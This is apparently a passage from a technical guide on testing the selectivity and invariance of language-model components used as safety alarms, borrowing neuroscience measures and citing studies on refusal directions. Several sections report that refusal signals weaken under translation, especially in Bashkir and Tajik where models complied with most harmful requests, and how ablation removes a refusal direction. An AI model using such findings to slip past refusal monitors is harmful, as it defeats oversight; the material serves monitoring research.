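A straight line accounts for three quarters of the variation in a perfect step, so a good linear fit is weak evidence that a response rises gradually. A better test is to fit an S-shaped curve as well:

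r = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x₀ is the level at which the response is halfway between its lowest and highest values, and k is the steepness. If the whole jump falls between levels 3 and 4, any large k fits about equally well, so the experimenter needs extra prompts between those levels to measure the steepness. The comparison should use topics left out of the fitting, because a curve with more adjustable parameters has an advantage on the data used to fit it.

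The experimenter should make this comparison separately for each topic. If a component's response jumps at level 2 for weapons, level 3 for drugs and level 4 for fraud, the curve for all three topics combined rises gradually.

The shapes also depend on how the experimenter chose the components. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested this in an audit of 17 open models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the neurons' activations at the number. Every model had neurons that tracked the size of the number well. The best neuron's correlation with it on held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models.

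When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, the top neurons were all monotonic, meaning their responses only rose or only fell as the number increased. This was inevitable, because a symmetrical peak in the middle of the range has a linear correlation of zero. They then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted held-out responses. In this ranking, 13% to 43% of the top 30 neurons had bell-shaped curves in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, and the share was much lower in most of the Qwen models. Outside the top 30, every model had hundreds or thousands of well-tuned neurons with bell-shaped curves.

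The exact shares depend on how the team defined a bell. They counted a neuron if a quadratic curve raised R² by more than 0.15 over a straight line and had its turning point between 5 and 36. A rise that levels off can pass this kind of test. For the example in the table, the quadratic raises R² by 0.19 and peaks at level 4.2, although the responses never fall. Some of the bells may therefore be plateaus, but not all are, since one neuron the team plotted, in Llama-3.1-8B, peaks near 18. A safer test for a peak would check, on new prompts, that the response is reliably lower at the top level than at the middle levels.

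The same bias probably affects safety components, because comparing harmful with harmless requests favours components whose responses differ between the two ends of the scale. A component that is most active on borderline requests could have the same average at both ends and never become a candidate. To find such components, the experimenter can rank all components by how much their average response varies between levels, whatever the shape of the curve, and then plot the curves on different topics.

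### d-prime

When two sets of prompts differ in spread, the usual formula for d-prime averages their variances:

d′ = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

*Sparse Coding and Temporal Pattern Learning Co-Mediated by Dual Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2026), a study of a simulated brain circuit, describes a d-prime of 1 as a common threshold for strong discrimination. That is lenient for an alarm, because if both sets of responses are roughly normal with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between their averages classifies only 69% of prompts correctly.

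Wu and colleagues also measured how selective single neurons were for concepts such as Paris or Einstein. They report figures for one representative model, in which the chosen neurons had a d-prime of about 6 on the data used to choose them but only about 2 on held-out data. Several concepts scored lower on held-out data than the control pseudo-concepts. If responses are normally distributed, a threshold that catches half of the on-target prompts gives a false alarm on about one in a billion other prompts at a d-prime of 6, and on 2.3% of them at a d-prime of 2.

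With only 5 prompts in each set, the best of 100,000 irrelevant neurons would reach a d-prime of nearly 6 by chance. Another of the audit's results held up better because it didn't depend on selecting individual neurons. Wu and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the residual stream in all 17 models.

Even on held-out data, d-prime describes only the two sets of prompts being compared, and it can understate the selectivity of a narrow component. Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 10 on the 10% of harmful requests that concern poison and 0 on all other prompts. It never activates on harmless requests, yet its d-prime for harmful versus harmless requests is only 0.47 because its activation varies so much across harmful requests.

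### Treves-Rolls sparseness

Lifetime sparseness needs no division of the prompts into two sets. The standard measure, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

where r is the response to each prompt. Suppose a component's responses to ten prompts are 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2, and the mean of their squares is 128/10 = 12.8, so a = 4/12.8 = 0.31. If a component is either off or on at one fixed strength, a is exactly the share of prompts that switch it on. The component in the example is thus about as selective as one that responds equally to three prompts out of ten.

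The lowest possible value of a is 1/n for n prompts, when only one of them produces a response. Many neurophysiologists therefore rescale it:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

In the example, S = 0.69/0.9 = 0.76. S is 0 when a component responds equally to every prompt and 1 when it responds to only one. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* (2026) uses S to measure how selective cells are for odours. Authors call both a and S "sparseness", but a selective component has a low a and a high S, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

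Rowekamp and Sharpee (2025), in *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, use a third version, the variance of the responses divided by their squared mean. This equals 1/a − 1, or 2.2 in the example, and is at most n − 1. They prefer it to the difference between the largest and smallest responses because it uses every response.

All three versions require non-negative responses. For example, the responses 5, −5, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0, so a is 0 and S is 1.33, although S should never exceed 1.

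The choice of zero point also changes a. Adding 10 to every response in the example raises a from 0.31 to 0.94, which makes a selective component look almost completely unselective. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, saw the same effect in neurons. They showed macaques 23 pictures of faces and 45 of other scenes, and recorded neurons in the temporal cortex that responded mainly to faces. The average a was 0.65 for raw firing rates and 0.33 after they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate and set negative results to zero.

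Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the raw rates, partly because the subtraction causes problems when a stimulus suppresses a neuron. Projections onto a direction have no natural zero, so the experimenter can subtract the average projection on ordinary prompts and then treat positive and negative values separately. The experimenter should report that baseline, because the value of a has little meaning without it.

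The value of a depends just as much on the choice of prompts. Adding 990 irrelevant prompts, each with a response of 0, to the original ten lowers a from 0.31 to 0.003, although the component is the same. In the macaques, the average a after subtraction was 0.33 for all the pictures but 0.60 for the faces alone. Comparing two components by their values of a therefore requires measuring both on the same prompts.

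Most importantly, a low value of a does not identify the concept that drives a component. If the response of 9 is to a bomb request, the component might be a bomb detector, but a would still be 0.31 if that response were to a bread recipe and the bomb request got 0. To name the concept, the experimenter has to look at which prompts produced the responses, using the tuning curve and near misses from the previous section as evidence.

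A high a can also mislead. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, point out that weak background responses can mask a rare strong one. For example, if a component's background responses to 999 prompts average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its response to one other prompt is 20, its a is 0.43, as if it responded to nearly half of the prompts. Counting responses above 10 would probably find only the strong one.

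It therefore helps to report both a and the share of prompts whose responses exceed a fixed threshold. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) used both kinds of measure on the units of artificial networks, and both showed sparser responses in larger networks. When the two measures conflict, a histogram of the responses usually shows why.

### Waydo's estimate for "Jennifer Aniston" neurons

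A component that responds to many concepts can look specific to one when it is tested with only a hundred stimuli. The best-known case involves neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that responded to pictures of one celebrity and to almost nothing else in the test. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues asked how many concepts such a neuron would respond to if they could test every concept.

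The study used recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. A unit is a set of electrical spikes that seems to come from one neuron, although some units combine spikes from several neurons. In an average session, the patient saw 88 images while electrodes recorded 42 units. A unit counted as responding to an image if it fired at least twice between 0.3 and 1 second after the image appeared and its activity was more than five standard deviations above its average before the image.

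The analysis starts with one neuron that responds to an unknown share p of all stimuli. If the experimenter shows it S stimuli at random, the probability of exactly s responses is

P(s | p) = C(S, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s stimuli out of S. Before the test, Waydo and colleagues treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all these values, each possible number of responses from 0 to S has the same probability, 1/(S + 1). Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the second, which gives the probability density of p after the test:

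f(p | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(S − s)

This is the Beta(s + 1, S − s + 1) distribution, which peaks at s/S and has a mean of (s + 1)/(S + 2). A neuron that responds to one image out of 100 therefore has a most likely p of 1% and an average p of about 2%. Both are far above the value for a neuron that responds to only one of the thousands of concepts a person knows.

Analysing each unit separately would overestimate p, because most units responded to nothing and the flat prior would dominate their results. Waydo and colleagues therefore derived a similar formula for all the units in a session together, assuming that they shared one value of p, and averaged the resulting distributions over the 34 sessions. The mean was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a looser threshold of three standard deviations. They concluded that p most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

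If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, as an older estimate suggests, 0.54% is about 50 to 150 objects per neuron. Neurons that seemed specific to one person in the test may therefore have responded to dozens of other objects that the patients weren't shown. Waydo and colleagues consider 0.54% an upper bound because the electrodes probably missed many silent neurons and because the patients saw mostly familiar people and places. They also mention that the neurons might instead signal how recent or familiar something is, in which case each neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

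### What 500 silent prompts rule out

The same formula applies to a component of a language model. Suppose a "bomb-making" feature responds to none of 500 off-target prompts. With s = 0, the probability that its true response rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(S + 1). Setting this to 5% gives

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/501) = 0.006

If a feature responds to none of 500 off-target prompts, there is a 95% probability that its false-response rate is below 0.6%. A rate just under that limit would mean about 6,000 false responses in a million off-target prompts. With no responses in S prompts, the limit is roughly 3/S, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no responses. If the feature responds to 2 of the 500 prompts, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

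The calculation also works for sensitivity. If the feature responds to 96 of 100 bomb-making requests, there is a 95% probability that its sensitivity is at least about 91%.

Both results assume that the test prompts are drawn independently and at random from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use. Suppose 5% of real requests are chemistry homework, the feature responds to half of them, and the test set contains no chemistry homework. The true rate of false responses is then at least 2.5%, four times the supposed limit, and adding more test prompts of the same kind would not reveal it. Paraphrases also weaken the result because they are not independent. If the 500 prompts are ten versions each of 50 questions and the component treats all ten versions alike, the limit is 5.7%, the same as for 50 prompts.

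If real requests are available, the experimenter can sample from them. Otherwise, it is better to calculate a separate limit for each kind of text, such as code, fiction and homework, and combine the limits according to how common each kind is likely to be. These calculations do not cover people who deliberately search for inputs that activate or avoid activating the component, because they do not choose their prompts at random.

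### Mostly silent neurons

Waydo's assumption that all neurons share one response rate turned out to be wrong. The original paper contained a hint of this. At a rate of 0.54%, an average session should have had about 16 units that responded to something, but the actual average was 8. The number of images that drew a response was close to the prediction, so fewer neurons than expected were producing the responses.

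Magyar and Collins tested the assumption directly on later recordings, in which patients saw 97 images on average. The table compares their counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with the counts predicted from their fitted response rates for 97 images.

| Images that drew a response | Units observed | Predicted if all units share one rate | Predicted with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
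| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

If every unit responded to 0.26% of images, far more units would respond to exactly one image than were observed, and almost none would respond to three or more. A model with two groups fits well, with about 6% of units responding to 2.6% of images and the other 94% responding to only 0.1%. Correcting for units that combine several neurons makes the contrast between the groups stronger. The two-group model also fits data from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, but it fits less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. Magyar and Collins regard the two groups as an approximation, since the data could not separate groups with similar rates.

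On the same assumption that people know 10,000 to 30,000 objects, neurons in the small group would respond to about 260 to 780 of them and neurons in the large group to about 10 to 30. Few neurons would be near the average of 50 to 150. Magyar and Collins also think people know far more concepts than this, probably hundreds of thousands or millions, which would raise all these figures.

Published examples mostly come from the neurons that responded, so they give a biased picture of the rest. Testing a thousand components of a language model and describing only the fifty that responded creates the same bias. Researchers can avoid this bias by counting how many components responded to no prompts, one prompt, two prompts and so on, and checking whether a single response rate could produce those counts before reporting an average.

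A component may also be silent because the test left out the inputs it responds to. Magyar and Collins suggest that neurons that hardly respond to famous people might respond much more often to musical tunes, and vice versa. Similarly, a language model component that doesn't respond to any request about weapons or drugs could still respond to many requests about fraud.

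## Testing invariance to wording, language and format

A component with a clear tuning curve for English questions may respond differently when the same questions are written in French, in slang or inside a code comment. The experimenter measures the curve again under each change and compares it with the original in both shape (which levels of harm produce stronger and weaker responses) and size (how strong those responses are). A translation can preserve the shape but change the size too much for the component to work as an alarm.

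### Comparing two curves

The main changes to test are paraphrase, translation, register (such as a formal letter or slang) and format. The experimenter should make one change at a time to the same set of prompts, and each changed prompt must keep its level of harm. Machine translation can soften or garble a threat, so fluent readers should rank the translated prompts again without seeing the original levels. Translation also changes the number of tokens, so the value at the last token is usually the safer one to use.

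The table gives an invented component's average responses to English questions at five levels of harm, and its responses to three changed versions of those questions. The alarm sounds when a response reaches 5.

| Version | Responses at levels 1 to 5 | Correlation with English questions | Alarm sounds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 0, 1, 4, 8, 9 | 1 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Translated questions | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4.5 | 0.995 | No level |
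| Scenes in an English story | 6, 7, 10, 14, 15 | 1 | Every level |
| English code comments | 4, 9, 0, 8, 1 | −0.23 | Levels 2 and 4 |

The translated curve has almost exactly the same shape as the English one, but its strongest response, 4.5, is too weak to trigger the alarm. The story version also has exactly the same shape, but even harmless prompts trigger the alarm. The code comments produce the same average and maximum response as the English questions, but the response no longer tracks how harmful the prompt is, which a measure of overall strength would miss.

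Correlation ignores the overall strength of the responses and any constant added to them. Fitting a straight line recovers both:

changed response = offset + gain × original response

The translation has a gain of 0.47 and an offset of 0.2, and the story has a gain of 1 and an offset of 6. The experimenter should report the correlation, gain and offset for every change.

Lowering the threshold for the translation may not fully restore the alarm's accuracy. Suppose the responses at each level have a standard deviation of 3 in English. The d-prime between levels 1 and 5 is then 3, and a cutoff halfway between the two averages classifies 93% of prompts correctly if the responses are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is still 3 in the translation, d-prime falls to 1.5 and the best cutoff classifies only 77% correctly. The lower threshold works as well as the original only if the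 standard deviation has also halved.

A high correlation over five averages is easy to get. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate at 0.98 with the English curve, so a component that tracks prompt length could pass if the prompts get steadily longer from one level to the next. Comparing 40 averages, for eight topics at five levels, is a harder test because the differences between topics must also match.

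Even a perfectly invariant component will show a correlation below 1 between languages, because each average depends on the particular paraphrases. The experimenter can estimate the ceiling by splitting each language's paraphrases in half and correlating the averages of the two halves. Suppose these half-set averages correlate at 0.9 within English, 0.8 within the translation and 0.8 between the two languages. Dividing the between-language correlation by the ceiling gives 0.8/√(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the choice of paraphrases.

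### Selectivity and tolerance in monkeys

Neurophysiologists have reached opposite conclusions about whether selective neurons are also tolerant, largely because some measured the size of the response and others measured its shape. Their evidence comes from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last purely visual stage of the object-recognition pathway.

In *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2007), Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues measured the selectivity of 94 IT neurons in two monkeys with the rescaled sparseness S, using 213 pictures, mostly of real objects. They then took a picture that strongly excited the neuron and changed the picture's position, size or contrast, or put another object next to it. For size and contrast, tolerance was the average fraction of the response that remained after the change. S correlated negatively with tolerance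 to all four changes, at −0.3 to −0.46, so more selective neurons tended to lose more of their response.

Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, measured tolerance in two ways in the same 99 IT neurons. They showed two macaques eight silhouettes, including a camel, a jeep and a jug, each at four sizes, four positions and four orientations. Their *absolute tolerance* compares a neuron's strongest and weakest responses to one shape across, for example, the four sizes:

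absolute tolerance = 1 − (R_max − R_min) / (R_max + R_min)

Their *relative tolerance* is the correlation between the neuron's responses to the eight shapes at one size and at another, averaged over all pairs of sizes. The table shows how each kind of tolerance correlated with selectivity.

| Change | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance | Relative tolerance, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
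| Size | −0.81 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Position | −0.77 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Orientation | −0.85 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A selective neuron's response might drop steeply when its preferred shape shrank, but it usually still responded most to that shape. A broadly tuned neuron responds about equally to all eight shapes, so a little noise can change their order. To correct for this, Zhivago and Arun divided each neuron's relative tolerance by the consistency of its responses between odd and even trials. The correction reduced the positive correlations but did not remove them.

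Zhivago and Arun doubt that neurons become less tolerant because they become more selective. Neurons that responded to few shapes were also sharply tuned when the experimenters gradually morphed one shape into another, which changes the object itself. These neurons seem to be sensitive to every kind of change, including changes that leave the object the same.

Background activity accounts for some of the negative correlation. Responses of 10 and 2 give an absolute tolerance of 0.33. Adding a background of 10 to both makes them 20 and 12, which raises the tolerance to 0.75 and lowers S. A neuron with a high background therefore looks both tolerant and unselective. After Zhivago and Arun subtracted spontaneous activity, the negative correlations weakened to between −0.46 and −0.66. Background cannot explain all of the effect, because subtracting it made little difference to the trade-off that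 Zoccolan and colleagues found.

*Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (DiCarlo and Rust, 2012) compared IT with V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. IT neurons were more selective for particular combinations of features and more tolerant of changes in position and size. Yet average sparseness was almost the same in both areas. The average neuron in either area responded at more than half its peak rate to about 10% of natural images. Greater selectivity for combinations of features reduces the number of images that excite a neuron, and greater tolerance increases it, so the two effects can cancel out.

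This is consistent with the trade-off, because DiCarlo and Rust compared the averages of two areas. Within each area, they too found that sparser neurons were less tolerant. They also measured selectivity for combinations of features separately from sparseness, whereas Zoccolan and colleagues used sparseness as their main measure of selectivity.

Sparseness can hide the same difference in a language model. Suppose an experimenter tests 10 topics in 10 languages, with one prompt for each combination. A component that detects French responds equally to every topic in French and to nothing in other languages. A component that detects bomb-making responds equally to that topic in every language and to no other topic. Both respond to 10 of the 100 prompts, so both have a Treves-Rolls sparseness *a* of 0.1.

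Any single index of tolerance has a similar problem. For the translated questions above, Zhivago and Arun's absolute tolerance is 0.67 at levels 3 to 5, the surviving fraction is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.995. A claim that a component is "invariant to language" means little unless the reader knows which of these indices it is based on.

### Concept cells

The human "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, also called "concept cells", show a visual invariance that no recordings from other animals have matched. Quian Quiroga and colleagues described these cells in 2005 in patients with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains the procedure. The experimenters first showed about 100 pictures six times each, then tested new pictures of whatever had excited a neuron. The most famous neuron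 responded to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Some neurons also responded to the person's written name, and a later study found responses to the spoken name.

Six showings were too few to tell whether two pictures of the same person produced equally strong responses. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore presented each stimulus 30 times to six patients. For each identity, usually a celebrity, they used three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a computer. They found 35 units that responded to at least one identity, for a total of 47 unit-identity pairs.

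In 77% of these cases, the unit responded more to the three pictures of the identity than to pictures of others. The units responded to the written name in only 38% of cases and to the spoken name in 45%. Responses were also more uniform between two pictures than between a picture and a name. When both stimuli excited the unit, the strength of the response differed significantly in 20% of picture pairs, 35% of pairings of a picture with a written name, and 37% of pairings with a spoken name. For 28 of the 35 units, a decoder could not identify which of the pictures the patient had seen from the response to a single showing.

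The percentages for names leave out every name that drew no response. When the team included those names, the share of picture-name pairs that differed in response strength rose to 57% for written names and 50% for spoken ones, while the share for pairs of pictures rose only to 25%. An experimenter who compares only the formats in which a component responds will overestimate its invariance in the same way. A significance test can also miss a small difference, so it is better to report a confidence interval for the gain.

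### Digits and number words

Wu and colleagues ran a comparable test on number neurons in their audit of 17 models. They took neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves for digits, such as "17", measured them again with words, such as "seventeen", and correlated each neuron's two curves. The correlation averaged between 0.59 and 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. One neuron they plotted, in Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.96.

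Those averages are less impressive given that randomly chosen neurons in the same models, used as a control, had average correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. This is probably because "17" and "seventeen" produce partly similar vectors in the residual stream, so any neuron that takes those vectors as input will respond somewhat similarly to both formats. The margin over random neurons was large in the Phi models but modest in Ministral-8B. In the Qwen models, the average for bell-shaped neurons ranged from 0.01 in Qwen3-14B to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-72B.

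The results show that some number neurons respond to more than a particular digit token. But they concern only the shape of the curves, so the words may have driven the neurons much more weakly than the digits did. The team also chose the neurons for their digit curves, which gave the digits an advantage. Choosing neurons by their word curves and testing them on digits would show how much this selection mattered.

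Tests of refusal components need the same kind of control. If the projection onto a refusal direction correlates at 0.6 between English and French, the experimenter should compute the same correlation for random directions and for directions for unrelated concepts, using the same prompts.

### The sensitivity of SAE features

A simpler first test for SAE features is whether a feature responds to new texts that resemble its known examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated this test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, including the 10 that did so most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote 10 new texts similar to these excerpts. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt includes the excerpts but no description of the feature, so a vague description cannot lower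 the score.

One study tested features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the tested features scored well. But among 1,347 features that did well on an automated interpretability test, 82 responded to no more than half of their new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's sensitivity. If a feature responds to 5 of 10 texts, and we assume a flat prior as Waydo and colleagues did for neurons, there is a 95% probability that its true sensitivity is between about 23% and 77%. But chance does not explain the overall result, because if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 90%, only about two would respond to 5 or fewer of their 10 texts.

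Low scores could also mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders became wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven different types. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. Wider autoencoders have room for more specific features, so absorption may explain part of the decline. If so, an auditor could recover some of the lost sensitivity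 by monitoring related features as a group.

The averages describe fairly common and simple features, because the team left out those with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% in the million-feature ones. A feature for a rare kind of dangerous request might have been excluded.

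The new texts also have the same limits as the examples. If all 15 excerpts are in English, the 10 new texts probably will be too, so Weng and colleagues' sexual exploitation feature, which missed a request in Hindi, could still get a perfect score. An experimenter can fix this by asking for new texts in Hindi, in slang or as code comments, and scoring each version separately. The score reflects only whether a feature responds, so the experimenter should also record how strongly it responds.

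### The refusal direction across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim of invariance for a safety component. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and calculated a difference-in-means direction for each language. The directions were approximately parallel, and interventions with a direction from one language generally worked in the others.

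Harmful and harmless prompts were nevertheless harder to tell apart outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, the score compares the average distance to prompts of the same kind (within) with the average distance to prompts of the other kind (between):

silhouette = (between − within) / max(between, within)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. As with the translated questions in the first table, translation changed the size of the difference more than its direction.

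The silhouette score is also misleading on its own. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts, which cluster tightly but are still poorly separated from the harmless ones. The score also depends on distances in every direction of activation space, including directions unrelated to refusal. Calculating d-prime for the projections onto the refusal direction would be a more direct test.

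Yoruba was the only language in this set that was clearly low-resource, meaning it has little digital text and few language tools. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At layer 30, the layer that gave the English refusal direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one. The Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to the English one (cosine about −0.01), and the Tajik direction also diverged strongly from it.

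The result for Bashkir means that the English direction would be useless as an alarm at that layer. When harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts are projected onto the English direction, the gap between their averages is

gap = length of the Bashkir difference vector × cosine

A cosine of −0.01 and a length of 20 give a gap of −0.2, so the English direction responds about equally to harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir.

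The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses. In Ivanova's tests, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Both studies therefore suggest that the refusal direction is shared among languages in which safety training works reasonably well.

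### Absent, or at another depth?

Ivanova also compared the directions at every layer. The Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. Ivanova concludes that the model has a refusal signal in these languages but encodes it at a different depth.

A peak in alignment is not enough to establish this. Comparing directions across the model's 48 layers and five token positions gives about 240 cosines for each pair of languages, and the highest would probably be above zero even if the directions were unrelated. A cosine near zero at layer 30 is also ambiguous, because a direction calculated from badly translated prompts may be mostly noise. Ivanova used machine translation and was least confident about checking the Bashkir prompts.

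The experimenter can test for noise by calculating the Bashkir direction separately from each half of the prompts. If the two directions are nearly parallel and both at right angles to the English one, Bashkir has a stable direction of its own at that layer. If the two directions are far from parallel, their difference from the English one is only weak evidence of a real difference between the languages.

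To find out whether the signal is at another depth, the experimenter should calculate one direction from English prompts and one from Bashkir prompts at every layer, then measure how well each separates harmful from harmless requests in new Bashkir prompts. They should choose the best layer using one half of the new prompts and measure d-prime on the other half. Repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how high a peak can arise by chance.

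| Bashkir direction | English direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the prompts at layer 37 | Separates them at layer 37 but not at layer 30 | The languages share a signal, at another depth in Bashkir |
| Separates the prompts at some layer | Does not separate them at any layer | The model distinguishes the prompts along a different direction |
| Does not separate the prompts at any layer | Does not separate them at any layer | The test found no linear signal |

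The last result would not prove that the signal is absent. The model may not understand the prompts, which the experimenter can check by asking it harmless questions in Bashkir about the same topics. The sample may also be too small to reveal a weak signal. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the standard error of a d-prime near zero is about 0.14, so a measured value of 0 is compatible with a true value of nearly 0.3.

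In Ivanova's interventions, directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not reliably change refusals in any language, including the one they came from. Adding the English direction, however, made the model refuse more often in both Bashkir and Tajik. The model can therefore refuse requests in these languages, and the problem may be that harmful requests in them seldom trigger the refusal mechanism.

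## Testing whether a selective component affects behaviour

A component can have a clean, invariant tuning curve even if nothing else in the model uses its activity, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. Ablation and steering test whether a component influences behaviour.

Some SAE features detect words in the input without promoting them in the output. In two Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found such features mainly in the first half of the layers, while features in the last third mostly promoted words they did not detect.

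### Why the best detector can be a weak lever

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream contains a concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives a perfect detector. But a step of length 1 along the detector's direction raises the first coordinate by only 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. Much of the step therefore changes a coordinate unrelated to the concept. The first coordinate alone is a better direction for steering, even though its noise makes it a worse detector.

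Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each set of examples and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for the noise, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences equally, so that no direction could win just by disrupting the model more.

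For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering along the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means, so choosing a direction by its selectivity would have given one with less effect on behaviour. For sentiment, the two directions had about the same effect.

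### Ablation as a test of necessity

To ablate a direction d of length one, the experimenter subtracts the residual stream's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

This sets the projection to zero, which may be a value the model never produces. If the projection averages 50 on harmless prompts and 53 on harmful ones, zero ablation also removes a constant that later layers may rely on, and the model may break for reasons unrelated to harm. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the projection to m, its average on ordinary prompts:

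h′ = h − (h · d − m) d

To test a neuron, the experimenter replaces its activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average (mean ablation). The two methods can give different results, so it is safest to report both. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in an image classifier, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) got similar results from both when ablating groups of neurons in language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that zeroing a few outlier neurons can harm a model generally, which could explain an earlier claim to have found a "language network".

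The experimenter should measure the specific behaviour on a continuous scale, because counting only wrong answers can make a component that affects the behaviour look almost irrelevant. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to a particular name when it is a sentence's indirect object, such as the person who receives a gift. Ablating one feature reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits (raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) on prompts with that feature's name, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Ablating the top five together reduced the average preference across all prompts from 3.71 to 3.47, but the model still chose the correct name 98.4% of the time.

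Redundancy can also hide a component's role. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating one unit had a negligible effect, but ablating the direction it shared with other units did 148 times as much damage as ablating a random direction.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain track decisions about moving dots, but *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes an experiment in which silencing them had no effect on those decisions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* later reported that silencing this area does impair decisions, but that monkeys compensate. A language model with fixed weights cannot relearn a task during the test, so if silencing a selective component doesn't change the model's behaviour, redundancy is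 the more likely explanation.

### Steering as a test of sufficiency

Steering shows whether extra activity in a component is enough to produce the behaviour. The norm-matched version is

h′ = h + c|h|d

where |h| is the length of the residual-stream vector and d has length one. At c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as h.

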